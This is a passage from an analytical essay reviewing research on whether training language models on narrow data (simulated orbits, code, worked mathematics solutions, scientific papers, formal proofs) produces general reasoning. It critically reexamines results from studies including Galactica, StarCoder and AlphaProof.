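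The two were closer on mathematics than this suggests. Yudkowsky, who expected sufficiently advanced AI to end the world, said he was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI first proving the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved statement about prime numbers. During the debate he had allowed that a system might prove a hard theorem by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns through self-play and searching deeply among them, without needing to understand mathematics as abstractly as people do. He thought designing microscopic machines was a different kind of problem.

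Yudkowsky thinks the important question is how the system acquired its skill. If it learned a general method for proving theorems, that method might work in other domains, but a system could prove the same theorems without one by using wide memory and deep search. Ngo saw no sharp line between the two. He thought that memorising more and more patterns requires increasingly abstract understanding, and that a system memorising patterns from the real world gradually improves its model of that world. He admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky replied that one could accept Ngo's view of memorisation and still doubt that GPT-like networks would reach human depth.

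Ngo also disputed the lesson from human evolution. He doubted that humans had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two species separated fairly recently. He suggested that chimpanzees have considerable general intelligence but did not evolve to apply it to the skills that technology requires. If so, a system trained on one domain might have capable internal machinery but use it poorly in other domains. Some fine-tuning could then reveal much more ability than a zero-shot test would.

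### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a good test of these arguments because a short law generates all the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where planets would be next. The training data was about 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. On systems the model had not seen, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

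Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics by fine-tuning it on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that already organised orbits by these quantities should have extended the functions sensibly to new cases. Instead, it often gave similar answers for physically very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

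Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For each of five samples of solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula each time, such as $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of them didn't include distance. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

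A small planet's mass makes almost no difference to its path around a much heavier sun, so the model may hardly have needed to learn the planets' masses to predict their orbits. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it did no better.

The format of the data explains part of the failure. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token, so the model began with no information about which positions were close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained model and found that its tokens encoded position only roughly ($R^2$ of 0.86), which is a poor basis for calculating distances. They then trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise so that small errors would not build up, and the predictions improved.

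What these new models learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100, a model encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the shape less well. The model given 100 positions also predicted the orbit better. It had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, which came before Newton's and is enough to continue a single orbit.

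This complicates the compression argument. Newton's law compresses the data better than Kepler's ellipses if the data includes falling apples, tides and cannonballs as well as orbits. In a dataset of isolated orbits, the ellipses are short, accurate and less sensitive to noise, so training on prediction puts little pressure on a model to learn Newton's law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues got a model to represent the force by limiting its input rather than by giving it more data. They showed only that the force could be read from the model's internal numbers, so the model might still not use it when learning a new task.

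A model with only a partial understanding of a domain can still do well on a new question about that domain. Vafa and colleagues also trained models on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned a model of another type to reconstruct the board, its version often had pieces wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. It had apparently learned as much about the board as its training required. Yet pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on the task of identifying which player had more pieces on the board.

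Training on broad data doesn't guarantee the right generalisation either. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of planets and a few values of the force, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor, even though their training data contained plenty of physics. The test was small and left out an important hint, but it means that narrow data can't fully explain the orbit model's failure.

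### One line of a sorting program

A similar choice between a shortcut and a fuller understanding comes up in code. This Python function puts a list of numbers in order, and one line is missing:

```python
def arrange(items):
    for i in range(1, len(items)):
        value = items[i]
        j = i - 1
        while j >= 0 and items[j] > value:
            items[j + 1] = items[j]
            j = j - 1
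        # missing line
    return items
```

The missing line is `items[j + 1] = value`. Take the list 2, 5, 3. When the function reaches the 3, it saves it as `value` and moves the 5 one place to the right. It then stops, because 2 is not greater than 3. The saved 3 now has to go into the place that the 5 left. To work this out, a model must know that:

- `value` holds a number that the function still has to put back;
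- the inner loop has moved every larger number one place to the right, which leaves a gap;
- `j` has ended up one place to the left of the gap, so the gap is at `j + 1`;
- the missing line comes after the inner loop but is still part of the outer one.

The model doesn't need to know what the numbers measure, why anyone would want them sorted, how slow this sorting method is on long lists, or who wrote the code. The only English it needs is Python's keywords, and even those could be replaced with arbitrary symbols.

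A model could also get the line right by memorising it, since the method, called insertion sort, appears in many textbooks and projects. If a programmer instead starts `j` at `i` and compares `value` with `items[j - 1]`, the correct line becomes `items[j] = value`. A model that follows the changing values will get both versions right, unlike one that has memorised only the common version. Following changing values could also be useful outside programming, for example in keeping track of stock in a warehouse.

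How strongly training favours that skill depends on how often it improves the model's predictions. Suppose that 95% of these programs use the first version and 5% the second. A model that knows only these proportions has an average loss of about 0.20 at the token where the versions differ, while a model that follows the loop has almost none. If the skill helps this much at one token in a thousand, it lowers the average loss over all the code by only 0.0002.

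Under the scaling law for code that Luo and colleagues fitted, a gain of that size is equivalent to using about 2% more compute in a run of $10^{21}$ operations, but about 17% more in a run of $10^{26}$. In the larger run, the model has already learned most of the common patterns, so rare cases account for more of the loss that can still be removed. The proportions here are invented and the formula is extrapolated far beyond the runs it was fitted to, but the calculation supports the idea that scale favours general methods. It favours only methods that help to predict something in the domain, so a model trained on isolated orbits can predict them without learning about gravity, whatever the scale.

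## What code teaches beyond programming

A model that has learned to track changing values through a sorting function might also be better at tracking them through a word problem or a legal argument. Many developers believe something like this, and they include code in pretraining even for models they don't expect people to use for programming. Researchers have tested this belief by training models on data with different amounts of code, including none. The early results favoured code, but the evidence for it weakened as researchers became stricter about what counts as code.

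### An early result in code's favour

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, reported that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code could outperform a text-only model five times its size on reasoning. The smaller model was trained on about 42 billion tokens of Python code and mostly Chinese text. They compared it with two text-only models from the Chinese PanGu family, one of the same size and one with 13 billion parameters.

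The mixed model beat the larger text model on five of six tasks. Two of the five were programming tasks, and its lead on the other three was small: 28.7% against 27.0% on questions from China's judicial examination, 46.1% against 45.2% on science, and 36.1% against 35.5% on analogies. It lost on logic, 40.9% to 45.5%. All the logic scores are multiples of 1/22, so the test probably had 22 questions, in which case the mixed model got one fewer right than the larger text model and one more than the smaller one.

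The 13-billion-parameter text model did no better than the small one on the judicial examination and slightly worse on science. Because the larger model had no advantage on these two tests, beating it there means little.

The training setups differed too. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, point out that the text-only models had read about 26.5 billion tokens, so the mixed model had nearly 60% more data. Some network details and training settings also differed, as did the vocabulary, which had 130,000 tokens for the mixed model and 40,000 for the others. Vocabulary matters because Ma and colleagues scored most answers by the probability a model gave to the text, which depends partly on how the vocabulary splits it up. On one reading-comprehension test, the mixed model scored only 8.7, while the text model of the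 same size scored 15.3. Code may well have helped, but this experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

### From no code to nothing but code

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million parameters from random weights, keeping the amount of data fixed at 200 billion tokens per model. Code made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data, and the rest was text that excluded GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They gave each model eleven tests of reasoning in English, such as choosing a sensible ending for a short story, and two tests of factual knowledge.

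Reasoning was best when code made up 25% of the training data, with an average score 3.4% higher than with no code. Reasoning scores held up until code reached 75% of the data and then fell steeply. The model trained on code alone scored 18.3% below the model trained on text alone. Knowledge scores only fell as the share of code increased. Compared with no code, they were 3.4% lower at 25% code, 31% lower at 75%, and 86% lower at 100%.

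The paper also gives absolute scores for a code-only model trained on 200 billion tokens. It scored 44.7 on reasoning and 1.5 on knowledge, while a text model trained on 400 billion tokens scored 49.0 and 9.5. The code model's reasoning score was only 9% lower, despite having half as much training data. One possible reason is that this code model's data included a fair amount of English documentation, since a fifth of the data was markup and more than half of the markup files were Markdown.

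Guessing would average somewhere between 35 and 40 on the eleven reasoning tests, since five offer two answers and most of the others offer three or four. On that rough estimate, the code model's score of 44.7 gave it between half and 70% of the text model's lead over guessing. That is a lot for a model trained on no novels or news, but we can't tell from the score how much came from programs and how much from the English around them.

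Aryabumi and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they also varied what went into a code-only corpus:

- Replacing 15% of the code with GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks raised reasoning by 6.3% and lowered programming scores by 9.4%.
- Replacing 20% with markup raised reasoning by 2.8% and lowered programming by 15.7%.
- Replacing 10% with synthetic Python problems, whose solutions a computer had verified, raised reasoning by 9% and programming by 45%.

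The gains from the issues, threads and markup probably come at least partly from the extra English. The synthetic problems look like better evidence that code itself helps. However, programming problems normally include an English description, and the dataset is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how much the descriptions contributed.

Code did better as a starting point for learning from text. Aryabumi and colleagues trained the code-only model on another 200 billion tokens, 90% of them text. Its reasoning score rose to 53.3, compared with 49.0 for the model trained on text for all 400 billion tokens. The code-first model also matched the text-only model's knowledge score after training on less than half as much text. This experiment is close to the fine-tuning test, and its results suggest that the model had learned something from code that was useful for English.

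The code-first model's advantage didn't last. When both models went through a short final stage on 40 billion tokens of better data, a fifth of it code, the text model rose from 49.0 to 54.1 and the code-first model fell to 52.1. The small amount of code in that stage, together with the better text, helped the text model more than starting with 200 billion tokens of code had helped the other model. Starting with pure code also wasn't the best choice, since a model that began with equal amounts of text and code finished at 54.9.

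### Which tasks gain and which lose

Averages over eleven tests can hide large effects on particular skills. Petty and colleagues tested models with 374 million parameters on individual tasks. In one series, they fixed the total at 132 billion tokens and raised the share of code from 0% to 90%. In a second, they gave every model 132 billion tokens of English and added code, up to half of the data. They trained five models for each mixture and fitted a straight line to the scores against the share of code.

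Code helped with translating English sentences into logical notation. In one version of this task, the sentence "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes

```text
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))
```

The hard cases put a familiar structure in an unfamiliar place. For example, a model might see phrases like "on the bed" attached only to the object of a sentence during fine-tuning, then be tested on one attached to the subject. On these cases, the fitted line rises by about 15 percentage points between no code and all code when the total amount of training data is fixed, and by about 17 when the amount of English is fixed. Adding more English instead of code slightly lowered the score. In the original version of the task, which uses more complicated notation, the models almost always failed the hard cases with or without code.

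Training on code made the models better at working out which noun plays which role. Logical notation looks a bit like code, so Petty and colleagues also checked whether the models had simply become better at closing brackets. In most cases, code made little difference to how often the brackets balanced.

Code also helped with arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. With the amount of English fixed, the fitted line for accuracy on five-digit problems rises from 19% with no code to 39% when half the data is code. The models with more code also trained for longer, which may account for some of the gain. When the total amount of data was fixed, the gain was smaller, and scores peaked at 40% to 50% code.

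The clearest loss was in turning active English sentences into passive ones. When the total amount of training data was fixed, the fitted line for this task fell by 42 points between no code and all code. Scores also fell on general knowledge, on finding the meaning that related words share, and on reasoning about fantasy scenarios. Those drops could be because code replaced some of the English in the training data. But general knowledge also fell when every model was trained on the same amount of English, from about 24% to 19% when half the data was code. Adding code must have done some harm of its own, perhaps by taking up capacity in a small network.

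With the total amount of training data fixed, code widened the spread of effects across the multiple-choice tasks and significantly improved the best quarter of them. The change in the average wasn't statistically significant. Petty and colleagues conclude that code is helpful on balance, which is a little more than this result supports. Code seems to strengthen skills that involve formal structure and weaken some that depend on language or facts.

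### Programs without the explanations

All of these experiments used code that came with some natural language. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to separate the two. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, divided into seven domains: web pages, code, mixed code and text, mathematics, Wikipedia, books, and multilingual text.

Their "code" is close to the pure code defined at the start. It is mainly standalone programs from GitHub, with comments and surrounding explanations removed. Notebooks, question-and-answer pages and Markdown documents went into the mixed domain, even when they contained a lot of code. Many of these documents use code to work through a problem in mathematics, finance or science, with explanations between the steps.

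Zhao and colleagues trained one model on the full corpus and another without the pure code, which they replaced with proportionally more data from the other six domains to keep the number of training tokens the same. Both training sets included the mixed documents. The model without pure code was far worse at programming but better at mathematics. The model with pure code scored 14.38% lower on average across the mathematical benchmarks, and it did worst on some of the hardest ones.

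In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the mathematical data without adding to it. To get more documents that lay out their reasoning in explicit steps, they trained a simple text classifier to tell 200,000 pieces of code from 200,000 pieces of ordinary text, then ran it on the mathematics and kept whatever it classed as code-like. The selected documents, which they call cognitive scaffolds, were mathematical solutions organised like programs and contained hardly any code.

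One sample problem is to find all integers $n$ for which $n^2+n+1$ divides $n^5+n^2+1$. The solution, in labelled steps, first reduces the problem to whether $n^2+n+1$ divides $2n+1$ and then narrows the possible values of $n$. Replacing some of the ordinary mathematics with documents like this raised the average mathematics score by 17.56%, while programming scores fell by only about 1%.

The table gives the relative change in score from each intervention.

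| Benchmark | Including pure code | Using more structured mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.4% | −6.3% |
| CMath (Chinese school mathematics) | −3% | −2.0% |
| MathBench | −10.2% | +14.5% |
| College Math | −12.5% | +30.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | −22.6% | +23.2% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% | +47.8% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.5% | not given |
| Average over all mathematical benchmarks | −14.4% | +17.6% |

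Zhao and colleagues argue from these results that earlier researchers overestimated how much code improves reasoning. They attribute the gains largely to documents that mix code or mathematics with explanation, which the earlier researchers had counted as code. This fits the finding that issues, threads and notebooks improved the reasoning of code-only models. But Zhao and colleagues never removed the mixed documents to see whether reasoning got worse, so their explanation is an inference. The experiment with structured mathematics doesn't settle the question either, because the selected documents were about five times as long as ordinary samples and had more steps. Long worked solutions chosen in some other way might have helped as much.

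The size of the performance loss from pure code is also uncertain. A large percentage loss can be a small difference in points when scores are low, and the appendix reports smaller effects for three of the four other models that Zhao and colleagues trained, with the pure-code version only 1.3 to 2.3 points behind on mathematics overall. For the fourth and smallest, which has a billion parameters, the overall gap was 5 points, but the average gap on the seven benchmarks listed for that model is only 1.2 points.

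OlympiadBench shows one of the biggest losses in the table, but all four of these models scored higher on it with pure code. The 5-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 15.6 with pure code and 12.9 without it. Results are more consistent on a set of 500 competition problems taken from MATH, where pure code lowered the score by 3 to 7 points every time. The appendix also lists identical overall programming scores, to two decimal places, for two models in all three training conditions. That looks like a copying error, and small differences in these tables don't deserve much weight.

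These models were much further from frontier scale than the size of the corpus suggests. According to the training details, each model was trained for 24,000 steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. If each sequence was 8,192 tokens long, a typical length, each model was trained on about 400 billion tokens, or 4% of the corpus.

There is fairly good evidence that pure code in a broad training mixture doesn't improve mathematical reasoning, since no model improved on average, but much weaker evidence that it does serious damage.

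### What removing code measures

Even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't show what a model could learn from code alone. Let $f(m)$ be a model's score outside programming when code makes up a share $m$ of a fixed number of training tokens. If $m_0$ is the share of code in the full corpus, removing the code measures

$$f(m_0) - f(0)$$

The effect of adding some code to the training data doesn't determine how well a model trained only on code would reason. In experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues, a model trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher on reasoning than one trained without code, while a model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the one without code.

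A removal experiment can also understate how useful code is. Suppose that programs and worked mathematics both teach a model to keep track of intermediate results. Removing the programs from a corpus with plenty of mathematics would do almost no harm, because the model could learn the same skill from the mathematics. Yet programs might teach that skill perfectly well in a code-only run, where they would be its only source. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained show a hint of such an overlap. Leaving out pure code changed which parts of the network handled some of the mathematical problems, as well as which parts handled code.

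The result also depends on what replaces the code. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with more of everything else, including mathematics. If a quarter of the corpus had been pure code, the model without it would have trained on a third more mathematics, which very likely would have improved its mathematics scores. They acknowledge that, with a fixed number of training tokens, including more code leaves less room for mathematics. When Petty and colleagues added code without removing any English, arithmetic improved. The two results are compatible if code helps with mathematics, but less than the same amount of mathematics data does.

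The fixed-budget comparison is the right one for deciding what to put in a general-purpose model. But a single-domain run has no mathematics or English data to displace, so the most relevant tests are of models trained on little except code.

### Models trained almost wholly on code

In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical...*, Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained small models from random weights, each on one of ten computer languages or one of three collections of English text. Most of the models had 124 million parameters and were trained for three passes over about 200 million tokens. In the main test, a model had to determine whether a set of facts in English proved a hypothesis, disproved it or left it unknown. Each prompt contained three solved examples.

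Nine of the ten code models scored between 29% and 35%, and the tenth, trained on Java, scored 5%. The Wikipedia model scored 14%, and the two models trained on web text scored zero. There were only three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%, close to what the nine code models scored. Those models had learned from the examples to reply with one of the three permitted words. The web-text models often didn't, and in the published samples one of them keeps repeating phrases from the prompt. The HTML model did as well as the Python model, even though HTML describes the layout of web pages and has no loops or conditions.

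Code quickly taught the models to copy the format of an answer, which is a simple kind of in-context learning but not logical inference. On a second test, which requires one-word answers about short stories, the code models scored between 3% and 7% and the text models 1% or less. With 774 million parameters, however, a Python model scored 7% and a web-text model 6%.

Uchiyama and colleagues then removed parts of the Python data. Removing the comments lowered the logic score from 34% to 23%, and replacing the names of variables and functions with random strings as well lowered it to zero. This is unsurprising because the test is in English and the names were most of the English that remained. Shuffling the names, which kept the words but destroyed the programs' meaning, also lowered the score to zero. They take this as evidence that the models had learned from how the parts of a program depend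 on one another. That may be right, but the original model scored only at chance, so the fall to zero reflects a lost ability to give a permitted answer rather than a loss of logical skill.

Fine-tuning the models on the logic problems reversed the order, putting the text models ahead. The code models therefore had an advantage only when the models had to learn from examples in the prompt.

StarCoderBase is a much larger model trained mostly on code. It has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 1% of the low end of frontier scale. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reports that roughly 20% of the training data was natural language, from GitHub issues, Markdown, notebooks and HTML. That is around 200 billion tokens, as many as the 470-million-parameter models above were trained on in total, so StarCoderBase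 is far from a pure test of training on code alone.

On school mathematics problems, StarCoderBase solved 8.4% when it wrote out its reasoning in English, while LLaMA-13B, a general language model of similar size, solved 17.8%. When the models could write a Python program and have a computer run it, StarCoderBase solved 21.5% and LLaMA-13B solved 16.9%. StarCoderBase could evidently turn a word problem into the right calculation more often than its score in English indicated. Part of its weakness in English came from having to reason and do the arithmetic in a form it had practised less.

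The model's knowledge was poor. It scored 34.2% on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects, compared with 46.9% for LLaMA-13B and 25% for guessing. It scored close to guessing on two tests of legal reasoning, but so did most of the other models compared.

StarCoderBase did best on tests made of symbols. It correctly completed 85.4% of nested-bracket sequences, more than any of the 15 other models compared, some of which had over 170 billion parameters. On reasoning puzzles in abstract symbols, it scored 44.0%, while the next-best model with public weights scored 30.4%. On reasoning puzzles in English, it scored 21.0%, behind four of the eight other public models.

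This contrast would appear if the model had learned to reason from code but remained weak in English. It would also appear if symbol puzzles resemble programs, as nested brackets certainly do. Solving school mathematics problems by writing Python is better evidence of transfer, because the problems describe everyday situations, but StarCoderBase's training data included enough English for it to understand them.

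## Models trained only on mathematics, programming problems or science

StarCoderBase was trained mostly on finished programs, which leave out much of the reasoning behind them. Worked solutions include more of that reasoning, but developers usually save them for post-training, after a model has been trained on trillions of tokens of general text. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, skipped the general text and trained randomly initialized models on worked solutions.

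### Learning from worked solutions alone

Hassid and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and programming, in four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The mathematics models learned from about 3.2 million solutions to problems from an online forum for competition mathematics, and the programming models from 2.6 million Python and C++ solutions to competition problems. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens. For the largest models, that comes to $8.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than a thousandth of the low end of frontier scale.

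They also trained two other sets of models on the same solutions. The first set was Qwen2.5, a family of general language models already pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. The second set started from random weights and was trained on 10 billion tokens of general web text before the solutions.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three tests, averaged over ten attempts per problem. MATH-500 has 500 high-school problems. AIME 2024, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 harder competition problems. LiveCodeBench V5 has 327 competitive programming problems.

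| Test | Parameters | Solutions only | 10 billion tokens of general text first | Full pretraining first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.5 billion | 74.4 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
| | 3 billion | 74.8 | 81.2 | 92.9 |
| | 7 billion | 79.5 | 88.0 | 93.6 |
| | 14 billion | 79.2 | 88.0 | 92.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.5 billion | 32.0 | 26.7 | 56.0 |
| | 3 billion | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.7 |
| | 7 billion | 42.7 | 50.7 | 67.0 |
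| | 14 billion | 41.7 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench V5 | 1.5 billion | 35.0 | 29.7 | 49.2 |
| | 3 billion | 41.5 | 41.6 | 55.6 |
| | 7 billion | 44.4 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
| | 14 billion | 51.0 | 53.9 | 60.3 |

Qwen2.5 models did much better after extra training on solutions alone. Under the stricter scoring, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 13.6% of MATH-500 before this training and 79.2% after it. Its score before the training was 56.5% when the scoring program looked for the answer anywhere in the output.

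The 14-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics solved an AIME 2025 problem, which was to find the sum of all number bases $b$ greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base $b$, those numbers are $b+7$ and $9b+7$. The model rewrote the second as $9(b+7)-56$ and concluded that $b+7$ must divide 56. The only divisors large enough are 28 and 56, which give bases 21 and 49. The model checked both and correctly answered 70.

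That is multi-step reasoning by any ordinary standard, but it doesn't show how far the skill extends. The makers of the training set had used a language model to remove questions that closely resembled the test problems. This still left other problems of the same type, and a competition forum must contain many about divisibility. Hassid and colleagues conclude that this kind of training works mainly by fitting a model to the kinds of problem in the tests. In Chollet's terms, the models acquired skill, but these scores don't measure their generality.

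Increasing model size improved programming scores more than mathematics scores. Between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the LiveCodeBench score rose by 16 points, while the MATH-500 score rose by 5 and stopped improving at 7 billion. The fully pretrained models also stopped improving on mathematics at 7 billion. A likely reason is that every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger mathematics models had little more to learn.

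In most configurations, adding a small amount of general text closed between 25% and 84% of the gap between the models trained only on solutions and the fully pretrained ones. The 84% comes from the 14-billion-parameter mathematics model, whose average score on four competitions rose from 29.0% to 42.2%, compared with 44.8% for full pretraining. The exceptions were the smallest models, which did worse on every test when also trained on the general text, and the 3-billion-parameter programming model, which hardly changed.

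Ten billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the 18 trillion that Qwen2.5 was trained on. Hassid and colleagues suspect that the text gave the models basic English and better starting weights, and that any knowledge of mathematics or programming in it mattered less. If so, most of the benefit of pretraining for these tests has little to do with the breadth of the larger dataset. But they didn't try starting with 10 billion tokens of something narrow, such as code for the mathematics models, so the benefit could come from the variety of the web text or from initial training on any text at all.

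### Zero outside the domain

Hassid and colleagues also tested the programming models on mathematics and the mathematics models on programming. Every model trained only on solutions scored 0.0% on every test outside its domain. This looks at first like strong evidence that training on one domain's data produces ability only in that domain.

However, the fully pretrained models did almost as badly. None scored above 0.1% on MATH-500 after training on programming solutions, or above 0.4% on LiveCodeBench after training on mathematics solutions. Yet before this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had solved 61.8% of MATH-500 under the lenient scoring.

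The model may have forgotten some mathematics while training on 100 billion tokens about programming. But the format of its answers could also explain much of the fall in its score. The strict scoring counts a mathematical answer only if the model puts it inside a "box", notation that marks the final result. Every solution in the programming data ended in a program, and if the model answered a mathematics problem that way, it would score zero even if the program would print the right number.

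Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that prompt format alone can have an effect of this size. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles and tested it on MATH-500 with different prompt templates (the fixed wording around each question). The model solved 73.2% of the problems with the template used in training and 1.8% with Qwen's usual template. The weights and the problems were the same, so the model hadn't lost its ability to do mathematics.

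The swapped tests therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned no mathematics from one that knows some but always answers with a program. Hassid and colleagues used the lenient scoring only on models that hadn't yet trained on solutions. Applying it to the swapped tests, and running any programs the models wrote, would show how much of the failure came from answer format. A better experiment would be to train the programming models on a few thousand mathematics solutions and see whether they learned faster than models starting from random weights.

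The experiment is also further from single-domain training than it looks, because general language models wrote the solutions. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ wrote the mathematics solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the programming ones. The solutions are long passages of English reasoning that include trying an idea, noticing a mistake and checking the result on small cases. These steps are probably one reason the new models learned so much from so little data, but DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ learned to work this way after broad pretraining.

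The programming problems bring in other subjects too. One published example describes a stack of cards and asks for their order after someone moves the bottom few to the top. To solve it, the model has to connect an English description of physical objects with positions in a list, so a model trained on thousands of such problems has learned more than code. The results show that a model can reason well within a narrow subject without broad pretraining of its own, though this may still depend on other models' broad pretraining.

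### Scientific text and formal proofs

Galactica, a family of language models with up to 120 billion parameters, was an earlier test of whether a specialised corpus could produce general ability. Meta trained the models for scientific work in 2022 on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from scientific papers (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022, *Galactica*). Training covered the corpus a little over four times, and the largest model showed signs of overfitting only at the start of the fifth pass.

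Taylor and colleagues then gave the models 57 tasks, mostly unrelated to science, such as spotting anachronisms and interpreting figures of speech. Each prompt included five solved examples. The 120-billion-parameter model averaged 45.3%, compared with 42.6% for OPT and 42.2% for BLOOM, two general models with about 175 billion parameters each. Even the 30-billion-parameter Galactica slightly beat both. Taylor and colleagues called this surprising because they had designed Galactica to trade some generality for better performance in science.

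OPT and BLOOM were weak for their size, so the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. On four-option multiple-choice mathematics questions, they scored 26.7% and 26.4%, barely better than guessing. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 35.7%. Taylor and colleagues plausibly attribute Galactica's lead on the general tasks to cleaner data, which wouldn't require limiting the data to a narrower subject.

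Galactica's data was also broad. It included textbooks, question-and-answer pages about science, 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and 7 billion tokens of code. Taylor and colleagues added about 360 million tokens of task prompts, including more than 250,000 multiple-choice questions. They kept the prompt format of the 57 general tasks out of the training data, but the model had still been trained to answer questions on many subjects. Papers on medicine, economics and physics share a formal style but little else that would make them one domain.

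The mathematics scores are a better guide to the value of specialising. On the MATH competition problems, Galactica solved 20.4%, while PaLM, a general model more than four times as large, solved 8.8%. Minerva, which is PaLM with further training on mathematical text, solved 33.6%. Specialised data helped, but the best result came from adding it to a general model. Minerva's size may account for part of its lead over Galactica.

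Hassid and colleagues' results suggest that the form of training data can matter much more than its amount. Their smallest mathematics model solved 74.4% of MATH-500, a sample of the same collection, after training with about 1/360 of Galactica's computation. Every document in their corpus showed how to solve a problem, while most of Galactica's text reported results.

AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind built to prove theorems, had narrower training than Galactica. It works in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. At its core is a network with 3 billion parameters that looks at what remains to be proved and suggests the next step. A search program tries out the suggestions and follows the most promising ones. According to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the network learned in three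 stages:

- pretraining on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text;
- training on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean;
- reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal statements, which it tried to prove or disprove.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. DeepMind used a separate system for geometry, and together the two earned 28 of 42 points, the first medal-level score by an AI system. But AlphaProof needed two to three days of further training on each problem it solved.

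AlphaProof is good evidence that a model can learn very difficult reasoning without reading novels, news or social media. It resembles AlphaZero more closely than any language model described so far does, but it couldn't start from the rules alone. AlphaZero could, because every game of chess begins from the same position and self-play generates all the practice a player needs. A theorem prover also needs a large and varied supply of statements to prove. To create one, DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Even a wrong translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

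Gemini also helped at the Olympiad, where some problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. A general model therefore determined which problems AlphaProof trained on and, in some cases, which statements it tried to prove.

AlphaProof's skill was uneven even within mathematics. With the most computation, it solved 75.7% of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The main tests were all mathematical, and the network can only output steps in Lean, so the results don't show whether it learned anything that would help with a legal argument, a travel plan or even an ordinary program.

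### Reinforcement learning on one domain

Other researchers have applied reinforcement learning in one domain to broadly pretrained models, and several have reported improvements in other domains. If training on mathematics improves a model's programming, one might expect a model trained only on mathematics to become a general reasoner.

Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) made a fairly direct comparison in *Falcon-H1R*, which describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They started every reinforcement learning run from the same model and changed only the training problems. They tested the results on AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics) and a newer version of LiveCodeBench.

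| Reinforcement learning on | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 79.6 | 60.4 | 64.6 |
| Mathematics | 83.1 | 61.3 | 68.6 |
| Code | 79.2 | 59.7 | 70.8 |
| Science | 77.7 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| Mathematics, then code | 82.1 | 62.2 | 69.6 |
| Mathematics and code mixed | 79.7 | 61.4 | 67.1 |

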